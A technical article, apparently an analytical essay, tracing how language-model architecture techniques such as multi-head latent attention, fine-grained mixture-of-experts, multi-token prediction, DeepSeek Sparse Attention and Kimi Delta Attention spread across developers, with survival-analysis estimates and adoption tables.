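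Researchers can also trace borrowing through code. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 164 language-model architectures in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, and counted how often one model's code takes its attention, feed-forward or whole-layer block from another's. Llama is the most common source, with 80 borrowed blocks, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 13. The share of new architectures that take at least two of the three blocks from elsewhere rose from 13% in 2023 to 81% in 2025. Around 2024, the library's programmers began writing new models as edits of existing ones, which could raise this share even if developers copied no more from each other. Türkoğlu could not separate this effect from real changes in design.

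Longpre and colleagues analyzed downloads of 851,000 models. Downloads show which models people use rather than which techniques developers adopt, since a model can be popular even if no other developer wants its design.

### MLA family by family

Combining the two datasets gives 17 families besides DeepSeek. Thirteen are in the survey, and four are from large companies that the survey leaves out: Tencent's Hy, Ant Group's Ling, Baidu's ERNIE and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The table gives each family's first known model of any size with MLA, and the lag from May 2024 in calendar months. For families with no known MLA model, it gives the latest model in either dataset.

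| Family | First model with MLA | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | MiniCPM3-4B | September 2024 | 4 |
| Kimi | Moonlight | February 2025 | 9 |
| LongCat | LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | 16 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 19 |
| GLM | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 21 |
| Ling | Ling 2.5 | February 2026 | 21 |
| Hy | Hy4-preview | August 2026 | 27 |
| ERNIE | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | November 2026 | 30 |
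| Qwen | None (latest: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026) | – | Over 31 |
| MiniMax | None (latest: M3.1-Flash, October 2026) | – | Over 31 |
| MiMo | None (latest: V2.6-Pro, September 2026) | – | Over 31 |
| Llama, Muse | None (latest: Muse Spark Open, October 2026) | – | Over 31 |
| Gemma | None (latest: Gemma 4 12B, June 2026) | – | Over 31 |
| Nemotron | None (latest: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, October 2026) | – | Over 31 |
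| Step | None (latest: Step-5 Preview, September 2026) | – | Over 31 |
| K2 (not Kimi K2) | None (latest: K2-Horizon, September 2026) | – | Over 31 |
| gpt-oss | None (latest: gpt-oss-120b, August 2025) | – | Over 31 |

GLM's date is an upper limit, because Zhipu's smaller GLM-4.7-Flash also has MLA, and Zhipu had already used that model for experiments described in the GLM-5 report.

The last nine rows are what statisticians call censored observations. Nobody knows these families' lags, only that they exceed 31 months. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they usually handle it with a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share that has not yet had the event by time t. For each month in which at least one family adopts MLA, let n be the number of families still without it just before,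 and d the number that adopt it that month. The share that holds out through that month is 1 − d/n, and S(t) is the product of these shares up to time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

| Month | Families without MLA (n) | Adopting (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 1 | 16/17 | 0.941 |
| 9 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 0.882 |
| 16 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.824 |
| 19 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.765 |
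| 21 | 13 | 2 | 11/13 | 0.647 |
| 27 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.588 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.529 |

S(t) first falls below 0.75 in month 21, so a quarter of the families had adopted MLA by then. It never falls to 0.5, so the median lag is known only to be longer than 31 months.

Leaving out the nine families without MLA, perhaps because they have no date to enter, makes adoption look faster than it was. The remaining eight lags have a median of 20 months, and the time by which a quarter of the families had adopted MLA falls from 21 months to 9. A reader would conclude that a typical developer adopts MLA in under two years, although more than half of the families in this sample haven't adopted it.

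Leaving out non-adopters also creates a false trend. In December 2025, only four of these families had used MLA, with a median lag of 12.5 months. A year later, the same calculation gives 20 months. The median rises because it now includes slower adopters that had not yet used MLA in December 2025, not because MLA's spread slowed down. The Kaplan-Meier values for the first 19 months would be the same in both years. This matters most for recent techniques, because only short lags have been possible so far.

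In this example all the censored families leave observation at the same time, so S(t) is just the share without MLA. The formula becomes useful when families drop out at different times. OpenAI arguably did, as neither dataset has an open-weight model from it after August 2025, month 15. If OpenAI leaves the sample then, n is one lower in every later row and S(30) is 0.504. Dropping every non-adopter after its latest model would be a mistake. The others' latest models all came out before month 30, so ERNIE would be the only family left when it adopted MLA, and S(30) would fall to zero. December 2026 is a more sensible cut-off for families that are still releasing models.

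The result depends a good deal on which families are in the sample. With only the survey's 13 families, S(30) would be 0.615 instead of 0.529. Even if the 17 families were independent random draws, the 95% interval around 0.529 would run from roughly 0.29 to 0.77. They are not, because developers read one another's reports and both datasets favour models that attracted attention.

Measuring from May 2024 can also overstate the lag for developers that started releasing models later. LongCat-Flash, the earliest LongCat model in the survey, already had MLA, so its 16-month lag probably reflects when Meituan began releasing models more than any hesitation about the technique. Developers can also abandon a technique after adopting it. MiniCPM adopted MLA first and had switched to a sparse form of GQA by June 2025, but the calculation counts it as an adopter throughout.

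### How economists measure adoption

Economists have faced similar choices for decades. In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly large firms in industries such as coal, steel and railways followed the first firm to use an innovation. One of his measures was the time until half of the firms had adopted it, which corresponds to the last row of the table of start and end events. He found that firms imitated faster when an innovation was more profitable and required less investment.

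*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country, separately from how heavily the country went on to use it. The same distinction applies to language models, because a developer can use a technique in only some of a model's layers. Ant Group's Ling 2.5 has MLA in 10 of its 80 layers. Zhipu used it in all 78 layers of GLM-5, but in only 11 of the 45 layers of GLM-5.3-Flash six months later.

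## How fast did fine-grained experts and multi-token prediction spread after DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek-V3 also built each mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer from many small experts and used multi-token prediction (MTP). Other developers could use these ideas without copying its attention design, and both appeared in other companies' models within about four months of V3's release in December 2024. By November 2026, at least ten of the 17 model families examined for multi-head latent attention (MLA) had used MTP, compared with eight that had used MLA. V3 probably had less influence on the adoption of small experts than the timing suggests.

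### Many small experts

Early open MoE models had a few large experts. Mistral's Mixtral had eight in each layer and sent each token through two. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., January 2024), a DeepSeek paper, described two drawbacks of this design: each expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of text, and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

DeepSeek solved this by cutting the experts into smaller ones and using more of them per token. A layer with four experts that sends each token through two has six possible pairs. If every expert is cut in half, the layer has eight, and a token can pass through four of them for the same amount of computation, which allows 70 combinations. In the paper's larger example, 16 experts with two active allow 120 combinations, while 64 quarter-size experts with eight active allow about 4.4 billion. With more combinations available, the router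 can choose one that fits each token more closely.

DeepSeek tested fine-grained experts on models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. A model with 64 quarter-size experts, including one shared expert, reached a loss of 1.808, compared with 1.867 for the older design with 16 full-size experts and the same total and active parameters. The older design needed experts 1.5 times as large to match the lower loss. DeepSeek did not go below quarter size in its 16-billion-parameter model because even smaller experts might have made the computation less efficient.

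A developer can also add experts without using more of them per token, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* reports that a small test model with K2's ratio of 48 total experts to each active one reached a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less computation than a model with a ratio of 8, and 1.39 times less than one with a ratio of 16. Between ratios of 8 and 32, each doubling saved about 17% of the training computation but also doubled the memory the experts take up. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, uses six of its 384 experts per token, which is a ratio of 64. Moonshot had rejected that ratio for K2.

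### The models of 2025

The table compares the main open MoE models of 2025 with DeepSeek's. The counts for Qwen3 and gpt-oss are in a survey by Li (2026), *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

| Model | Released | Routed experts per MoE layer | Used per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | January 2024 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 256 | 8 | 1 |
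| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 128 | 8 | None |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 160 | 8 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 128 | 4 | None |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 512 | 10 | 1 |

A model with many experts does not always have small ones. Each expert in Llama 4 Maverick has a hidden layer with a width of 8,192, four times that in DeepSeek-V3. Maverick also has an MoE layer only in every other block. OpenAI's experts are also large for the size of its models. Raschka compared the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with a Qwen3 model that has a similar number of active parameters. gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts with a width of 2,880, while the Qwen3 model has 128 with a width of 768.

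Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had adopted small experts by July 2025. Meta and OpenAI also adopted MoE but kept their experts large. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out 15 months after the DeepSeekMoE paper but only four months after DeepSeek-V3.

### Shared experts and load balancing

DeepSeek's evidence for shared experts was weaker than its evidence for small ones. Making one expert in the older design a shared one improved most benchmark scores. Having one, two or four shared experts made almost no difference, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. Switching off the shared expert in a finished model and using one more routed expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. However, that model had learned to rely on its shared expert, so the test does not show how well a model trained without one would do.

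Other developers have switched between using and omitting a shared expert. Alibaba dropped it in Qwen3 and brought it back in Qwen3-Next. MiniMax had none in M2 but added one in M3, released in June 2026. Meta, by contrast, left it out of Muse Spark Open that October. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models have none either. According to Raschka, most of the other large models of late 2026 have one or two, including those from Moonshot, Tencent, Ant Group, Baidu and StepFun.

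Developers also disagree about how to spread work evenly across the experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the rest get too little training, and the chips that hold the overused ones slow everything down. The traditional remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use added to the training objective. A strong penalty makes the model worse, since it can push tokens towards less suitable experts.

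DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by 0.001. If a token scores 0.62 with a busy expert and 0.60 with an idle one, and both biases start at zero, the totals after eleven steps are 0.609 and 0.611, so the token goes to the idle expert. The bias affects only this choice, and the weight of the expert's output still depends on the original score.

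In a test model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalties with the bias method raised the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3, although MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. Another experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* helps explain the benefit. The usual penalty pushes the model to use its experts evenly within each text, which stops them from specialising in, say, mathematics. DeepSeek trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a penalty that encouraged even use only across a whole batch of texts. Its loss was 2.253, the same as with the bias method, compared with 2.258 for the usual penalty.

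Balancing over many texts at once therefore seems to be the important choice, and developers can do that with either method. Li writes that Qwen3 balances its experts across the global batch, while Tencent's Hy3-preview uses an expert bias. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same combination as V3, the bias method with a slight penalty for imbalance within a text. Developers have not settled on one method, perhaps because the choice makes little difference.

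### How multi-token prediction works

Multi-token prediction (MTP) trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of one, which gives it more feedback from the same text. DeepSeek took the idea from a 2024 paper by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, who added several independent output heads to the model. Each head predicted a token a different distance ahead, without seeing the tokens in between.

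DeepSeek made the predictions in sequence instead. V3 has one extra module, which predicts the token after next. During training, the module receives the main model's final vector for the current position and the embedding of the actual next token, which is the vector that represents that token. It merges the two into a single vector of 7,168 numbers, passes this through one more transformer block and uses the main model's output layer to make its prediction. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

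total loss = next-token loss + λ × MTP loss

DeepSeek set λ, the weight on the multi-token prediction (MTP) loss, to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and to 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. With more than one MTP module, the MTP loss would be the average of the modules' losses.

DeepSeek trained models with and without multi-token prediction and removed the extra module before testing, so both versions needed the same compute to run. In the larger pair, with 229 billion parameters, multi-token prediction raised the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7 and on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 72.3 to 74.0. MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6, and the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 9.2-point gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers.

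The multi-token prediction module can also speed up text generation after training, through a technique called speculative decoding. The module drafts one token beyond the one the main model has just produced. In its next pass, the main model checks the draft and, if it accepts it, also produces the token that follows. DeepSeek found that V3 accepted 85% to 90% of these drafts. Each pass therefore produces 1.85 to 1.9 tokens on average instead of one, which is consistent with the 1.8-fold speedup DeepSeek measured.

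Drafting several tokens in a row is harder, because the software has to run the module repeatedly on its own guesses, which V3's module was not trained for. Zhipu therefore trained GLM-5 with three MTP layers that share parameters, so they learn to predict several steps ahead but take up no more memory than a single layer. *GLM-5* reports that, with four drafting steps, the model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, 8% more than DeepSeek V3.2's 2.55. Zhipu used its own private prompts, though, and some of the difference could come from one model's writing being more predictable than the other's.

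Alibaba and NVIDIA were also working on this. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-Next's MTP module over several steps in September 2025, so that training matched how the module works during generation. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026, a month after GLM-5, also has an MTP head that shares its weights across steps. A month is far too short to pretrain a model of that size, so NVIDIA almost certainly chose this design before it could read about Zhipu's.

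### How multi-token prediction spread

The table gives an early model with MTP from each of ten families. The lags are upper limits, because an earlier release may have omitted its MTP module.

| Family | Early model with MTP | Released | Months after DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo | MiMo-7B | April 2025 | 4 |
| GLM | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 7 |
| Qwen | Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 9 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 10 |
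| Step | Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 14 |
| Nemotron | Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 15 |
| Ling | Ling 2.6 | April 2026 | 16 |
| Hy | Hy3-preview | April 2026 | 16 |
| LongCat | LongCat-2.5 | November 2026 | 23 |
| ERNIE | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | November 2026 | 23 |

At least eight families had MTP 16 months after V3. MLA did not reach eight until 23 months after V3, even though DeepSeek had published it seven months before V3. Five of the families with MTP (MiMo, Qwen, MiniMax, Step and Nemotron) are not known to have used MLA, so these developers were not copying V3 as a whole. MTP works with any kind of attention, and developers can remove the module if they are disappointed with it.

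Llama 4 and Kimi K2 probably did not use MTP, but the evidence is indirect. Raschka does not name either among the models that use it, and Moonshot's table of architectural differences between K2 and V3 has no entry for it. If Moonshot did leave MTP out, it was one of the few parts of V3 that the company chose not to copy.

By late 2026, some developers were using methods other than MTP to draft tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models have a separate five-layer drafting network called DFlash, and MiniMax M3.1-Flash has a draft head called DSpark. Tencent's Hy4-preview, released in August, had 10 billion MTP parameters, but the final Hy4, released in November, instead had a 3.3-billion-parameter drafter that reuses the main model's KV cache. DeepSeek kept V3's MTP design unchanged in V4.

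### How much of this was DeepSeek-V3's doing?

Llama 4 and Qwen3 came out only about four months after V3. DeepSeek needed 3.7 days of pretraining per trillion tokens on its 2,048 chips, or about 55 days for all 14.8 trillion. Another company could therefore have read the V3 report in January, pretrained a similar model and released it in April. But it would have had little time for test runs or post-training, and V3 attracted wide attention only after DeepSeek released R1 in late January.

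Alibaba, xAI and Meta probably would have built MoE models in 2025 without V3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-MoE already had a shared expert, and the Qwen2.5 series is older than V3, whose report compares V3 with a Qwen2.5 model. Grok 2.5, which xAI used in its products in 2024 and released openly in 2025, had eight large experts and an extra network that worked much like a shared expert. Meta used large experts in only half of the blocks, which is hard to explain as an imitation of V3.

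V3's influence is much clearer in models that reproduce its details, such as K2 and GLM-4.5. V3 was useful to Moonshot and Zhipu because it proved that small experts worked in a model with 671 billion parameters. The DeepSeekMoE paper had not shown this, because its largest experiment, at 145 billion parameters, was preliminary.

The case that V3 caused the spread is stronger for multi-token prediction (MTP) than for fine-grained experts. Meta's paper on MTP was public in 2024, yet Meta apparently did not use the method in Llama 4. Raschka describes the version in GLM-5 as DeepSeek-style. V3 gave developers a tested design and measurements from a large model. It also gave them faster generation as a second reason to use MTP.

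DeepSeek later abandoned some details that others had copied. In K2, Moonshot had already cut the ordinary feed-forward layers at the start of the model from V3's three to one, and had removed V3's grouping of experts, which restricts where a token can go. Nine months after K2, DeepSeek replaced the ordinary layers in V4 with MoE layers that use a fixed rule to assign each token to its experts, and removed the limit on how many groups of chips a token can reach. DeepSeek may have learned from Moonshot's changes, or both companies may have found independently that they no longer needed these precautions.

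### Latent experts

A newer change to the expert layer, called latent MoE, started with NVIDIA. Its Nemotron 3 Super, released on 11 March 2026, compresses each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before it reaches the routed experts, then expands their combined output back to 4,096. This shrinks each routed expert's weight matrices to a quarter of their size, so a layer can hold and use about four times as many experts with roughly the same memory and computation. NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 Nano has 128 routed experts and uses six per token, while Super has 512 and uses 22. Super's shared expert still works on the full vector.

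Meta used latent MoE seven months later in Muse Spark Open, which halves each token's vector from 8,192 numbers to 4,096 and sends it through eight of 256 experts. Baidu followed in November with ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. The non-commercial Marin project also released one that month, with vectors half the usual width.

Moonshot was faster, releasing Kimi K3 on 27 July, four and a half months after Nemotron 3 Super. K3 has 896 routed experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls its latent experts essentially the same as those in Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had come out less than eight weeks before K3. Moonshot could not have waited for Ultra, and even Super's release would have left it little time to test the idea and pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It may have learned of NVIDIA's plans earlier, from the December 2025 announcement of the Nemotron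 3 series. It could also have thought of the design itself, because MLA, which Moonshot had used since Moonlight, compresses keys and values in much the same way.

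## Does an architecture change spread faster if it can be added to a trained model?

Developers usually have to wait for their next pretraining run to adopt a change like multi-head latent attention (MLA). They can, however, retrofit DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), adding it to a trained model with a little more training. DeepSeek released DSA on 29 September 2025, and Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) a month later. Both reduce the computation needed to process long texts, but KDA normally requires a new pretraining run. DSA reached another developer in half the time KDA took, as expected if retrofitting speeds up adoption. A year after its release, though, DSA had spread no further than KDA had at the same point.

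### How DSA chooses what to read

DSA's indexer uses little compute to scan the earlier tokens and select up to 2,048 that look relevant. The main attention then processes only those.

The indexer has several heads of its own. Each head j computes a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ from the current token. Every earlier token s has one short key kₛ, which all the indexer's heads share. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the score of token s as a sum over the heads:

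score = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.5 and 1, and their comparisons with an earlier token come to 3 and −2. The token then scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. It doesn't delete the others, so it can still select them for the next token.

In a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention reads only one earlier token in 64, but *GLM-5* reports that DSA cuts the computation for attention in long texts by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. One reason is that the indexer still scores every earlier token in every layer. Each score takes little computation, but *IndexCache* (2026), a paper on speeding up DSA, notes that together the scores make up a significant part of the attention computation in long texts.

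DSA is easy to retrofit because it leaves the existing attention in place. In a text of up to 2,048 tokens, its indexer selects every token, so the layer gives the same result as before. In longer texts, the model still uses the queries, keys and values it learned in pretraining and only has to adapt to attending to fewer tokens.

### Adding DSA to a trained model

DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, the last version of its V3.1 model, and trained in two stages. It first froze all the existing weights and trained only the indexer, teaching it to imitate the main attention. For each token, DeepSeek added up the attention weights from all the heads, rescaled them to sum to 1, and trained the indexer to give the same distribution. This took 1,000 steps with 16 texts each:

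1,000 × 16 × 131,072 tokens = 2.1 billion tokens

DeepSeek then switched on token selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps of 480 texts each, or 943.7 billion tokens in total. The main model learned to predict text using only the selected tokens, while the indexer continued to learn from the main attention.

The result, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on DeepSeek's benchmarks. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, also rated the two models about equally. On AA-LCR, an independent test with long documents, the new model scored four points higher. But it had also trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which could have hidden a small drop in quality from the sparse attention.

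Zhipu's experience with GLM-5 is better evidence on this point, because Zhipu used much less extra training. It added DSA at the very end of pretraining, after extending the model's context. The indexer trained alone on 2.8 billion tokens, and the whole model then trained on 20 billion, compared with 28.5 trillion for the base model as a whole:

20 billion ÷ 28.5 trillion = 0.07%

DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for this stage, 47 times Zhipu's 20 billion and about 6% of the number used in V3's original pretraining. That pretraining took 3.7 days per trillion tokens. At the same speed, Zhipu's tokens would take less than two hours, DeepSeek's about three and a half days, and all 28.5 trillion 105 days. Long texts need more computation per token, so the real adaptation times were longer, but they were still very short compared with pretraining.

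Zhipu compared the base model before and after the change on four tests with texts of 128,000 tokens:

| Test | Task | MLA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-NIAH | Answer several queries about facts hidden in a long text | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MV-NIAH | Find several hidden values that belong together | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from different documents | 66.3 | 63.0 |

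DSA did slightly better on average. The 6.3-point gain on SQuAD is suspicious, since reading fewer tokens gives a model no new information. The extra training or noise may explain both that gain and the drop on HotpotQA. Zhipu also trained both versions on the same examples of good answers and found no difference in training loss or benchmark results.

A trial on the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash shows why the whole model needs some training. With only the indexer trained, the model's score on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, fell from 79.21 to 71.35 at 128,000 tokens, though it hardly changed on short texts. This drop shows that DSA's selection can miss tokens the model needs, although *GLM-5* describes DSA as "lossless by construction". After Zhipu trained the whole model on 150 billion tokens, the score at that length was only 0.35 points below the original, and the model did slightly better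 than before at 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

### Why KDA normally needs a new pretraining run

KDA is a form of linear attention, which removes the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1 (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Without the softmax, a layer can merge all earlier keys and values into one matrix of fixed size, called the state, instead of storing each one separately. In Kimi K3, the state is 128 × 128, or 16,384 numbers per head (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). Ordinary attention with keys and values of 128 numbers each would store that many after 64 tokens.

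A fixed-size memory eventually fills up, so KDA has to manage what it holds. For each new token, it first fades the old contents. Gated DeltaNet, the related method that Alibaba uses in Qwen3.5, fades the whole matrix at one rate, while KDA has a separate rate for each of the 128 entries in a key. KDA then looks up what the faded state returns for the new key k, compares this with the new value v, and writes part of the difference into the state. With slightly different symbols, *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update as:

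F = SD

new S = F + β(v − Fk)kᵀ

Here S is the old state, D contains the fading rates, F is the faded state and β controls how strongly the layer corrects it. If k has length 1 and β is 0.5, looking up k in the new state returns a value halfway between Fk and v. The layer produces its output by looking up the token's query in the new state.

A KDA layer therefore can't go back to an individual token after merging it into the state. A trained attention layer has learned to look up individual tokens, and the layers above it depend on the results. If KDA replaced it, the model would have to learn what to store, what to correct and how quickly to forget. Conversion is possible but has so far reduced accuracy. When Zhipu replaced half the attention layers of a 9-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet, the model was still 11 points behind on RULER at a context length of 128,000 tokens after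 training on another 190 billion tokens.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025), the paper that introduced KDA, calls its design a "drop-in replacement" for full attention, meaning that a developer can use it in a new model. Moonshot pretrained its own 48-billion-parameter test model with a combination of KDA and MLA layers. With the same training recipe, this model did better than a pure MLA model on every task Moonshot evaluated. It also needed up to 75% less KV cache and generated text up to six times faster at a context of one million tokens. Moonshot released the weights and the code for running KDA efficiently, so other developers could start testing the design at once.

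### Who adopted them, and when

The table lists each developer's first known model with DSA or KDA, using Raschka's release dates. It counts time from 29 September 2025 for DSA and from 30 October 2025 for KDA, when Moonshot published the paper.

| Technique | Model | Released | Months after publication | Layers using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 11 February 2026 | 4.4 | 78 of 78 |
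| DSA | Hy4-preview (Tencent) | 28 August 2026 | 10.9 | 78 of 78 |
| DSA | Naive-N0.5-Flash | 27 September 2026 | 11.9 | 9 of 48 |
| DSA | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | 13.0 | 72 of 72 |
| DSA | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 13.2 | 24 of 93 |
| DSA | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | 5 November 2026 | 13.2 | 6 of 43 |
| KDA | Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 22 July 2026 | 8.7 | 36 of 48 |
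| KDA | Kimi K3 (Moonshot's own flagship) | 27 July 2026 | 8.9 | 69 of 93 |
| KDA | Ling 3.0 Flash (Ant Group) | 4 August 2026 | 9.1 | 35 of 42 |
| KDA | GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu) | 26 August 2026 | 9.9 | 34 of 45 |

Upstage, a South Korean company, released a KDA model five days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Upstage must have chosen KDA based on the Kimi Linear paper and its own tests, without waiting to see whether KDA worked in a very large model. Ant Group released its model only eight days after K3, so it must also have decided to use KDA much earlier.

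### Converting Kimi K3

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a retrofit, because Moonshot had already released the original model, K3. K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use MLA with an added output gate. According to Raschka's notes, Moonshot kept all the KDA layers and changed the other 24 to DSA. Those 24 layers were the ones that still attended to the whole text for each new token.

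Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not repeat the pretraining. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after K3's.

The conversion made the KV cache slightly larger, because each of the 24 layers now also has to store a key of 128 numbers for the indexer. At two bytes a number, this adds:

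24 layers × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 6,144 bytes, or 6 KiB per token

This accounts for the whole increase in Raschka's figures, from 27 to 33 KiB. In return, each of these layers reads at most 2,048 stored tokens at a time, even when the text is a million tokens long.

Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning than K3. The score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, and the price of the model on Moonshot's service fell by about a third. Neither change can be credited to DSA alone, but the higher score suggests that the conversion caused no serious damage, at least on programming.

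### Did retrofitting make the difference?

The best evidence that DSA spread faster because it can be added to a trained model comes from Zhipu, which adopted both DSA and KDA. It released GLM-5, which uses DSA, 4.4 months after DSA came out, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses KDA, 9.9 months after KDA came out. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and 45 layers, compared with GLM-5's 744 billion and 78, so Zhipu almost certainly pretrained it separately. Zhipu would have had to choose KDA before starting that pretraining, but it could have started pretraining GLM-5 before deciding to use DSA. At DeepSeek V3's training speed, pretraining GLM-5 would have taken 105 of the 135 days between DSA's release and GLM-5's, though Zhipu may have had more chips and needed less time.

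The number of adopters gives less support to the idea that changes spread faster if they can be added to a trained model. One year after publication, three outside developers had released models with DSA: Zhipu, Tencent and the developer of Naive-N0.5-Flash. KDA also had three after one year: Upstage, Ant Group and Zhipu. DSA took the lead only after its first year, when Mistral, Moonshot and Baidu adopted it within eight days. By then, DeepSeek had replaced DSA with a compressed form of sparse attention in V4, in April 2026.

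Moonshot could have adopted DSA much sooner. Kimi K2 already used MLA, the kind of attention DeepSeek built DSA for. Moonshot released three K2 updates between January and June 2026, each with ordinary MLA in all 61 layers. Mistral also released a new model with ordinary MLA in March. Both companies could have tried DSA with little extra training, so something else must have held them back. They may have doubted that it would help enough at the context lengths they offered, or they may not have wanted to change their serving software. Moonshot was also working on KDA, its own method for handling long contexts.

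Most companies that adopted DSA used it in a new model. Tencent's Hy4-preview, Mistral Large 4 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base all differ in size from their predecessors, so their developers had to pretrain them anyway. These developers may still have added DSA late in training, as Zhipu did. Only Moonshot and the developer of Naive-N0.5-Flash are known to have added DSA to a model that was already public, both about a year or more after DSA's release.

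The two techniques also differ in ways unrelated to retrofitting. DeepSeek introduced DSA in a model with 671 billion parameters, while Moonshot first demonstrated KDA in one with 48 billion. This should have helped DSA, since other developers had less reason to doubt that it would work in a flagship model. But DeepSeek had designed DSA for MLA, which most developers did not use in late 2025. Upstage combined KDA with ordinary grouped-query attention (GQA). DSA also works with GQA in Naive-N0.5-Flash, but someone had to adapt it first.

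The count also depends on what qualifies as DSA. By September 2026, MiniMax, Alibaba, Meituan and StepFun each had their own form of sparse attention. Meituan's selects 2,048 tokens at a time, like DSA. If all four derive from DSA, it spread to seven developers in its first year, clearly more than KDA. But research on sparse attention predates DSA, so these developers may not have started from it.

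With only two techniques to compare, one lucky early adopter could account for the difference between their shortest lags, 4.4 and 8.7 months. Zhipu's case does show that the lag can be short when a developer wants the technique and has a suitable model to retrofit. KDA's lags all fall between 8.7 and 9.9 months, roughly what one might expect if several developers read the paper, ran some tests and then each had to pretrain a model. DSA's range from 4.4 to 13.2 months. Retrofitting seems to have shortened the minimum lag but changed the typical lag little.

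### Borrowing in both directions

In 2025, most of the documented borrowing among DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu was from DeepSeek. By late 2026, Zhipu was using Moonshot's KDA, and Moonshot had added DeepSeek's DSA to a model built around KDA.

Zhipu was the first to combine KDA and DSA. GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 KDA layers and 11 DSA layers, along with DeepSeek's version of hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out ten weeks later with nearly the same ratio, 69 KDA layers to 24 DSA layers. Moonshot may have taken the combination from Zhipu, or it may have come up with the idea independently, since the MLA layers in K3 were an obvious place to use DSA.

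Zhipu also improved on DSA. *IndexCache*, published in March 2026, proposed letting several layers share one indexer's selection instead of each making its own. GLM-5.2, released in June, did this by reusing each selection in the next three layers. This meant fewer layers had to store indexer keys, which shrank the cache from 107.25 to 93 KiB per token. Tencent's Hy4-preview, released ten weeks later, also shares selections between layers. It has the same number of layers and the same cache size as GLM-5.2, which suggests Tencent followed Zhipu's version of DSA more closely than DeepSeek's.

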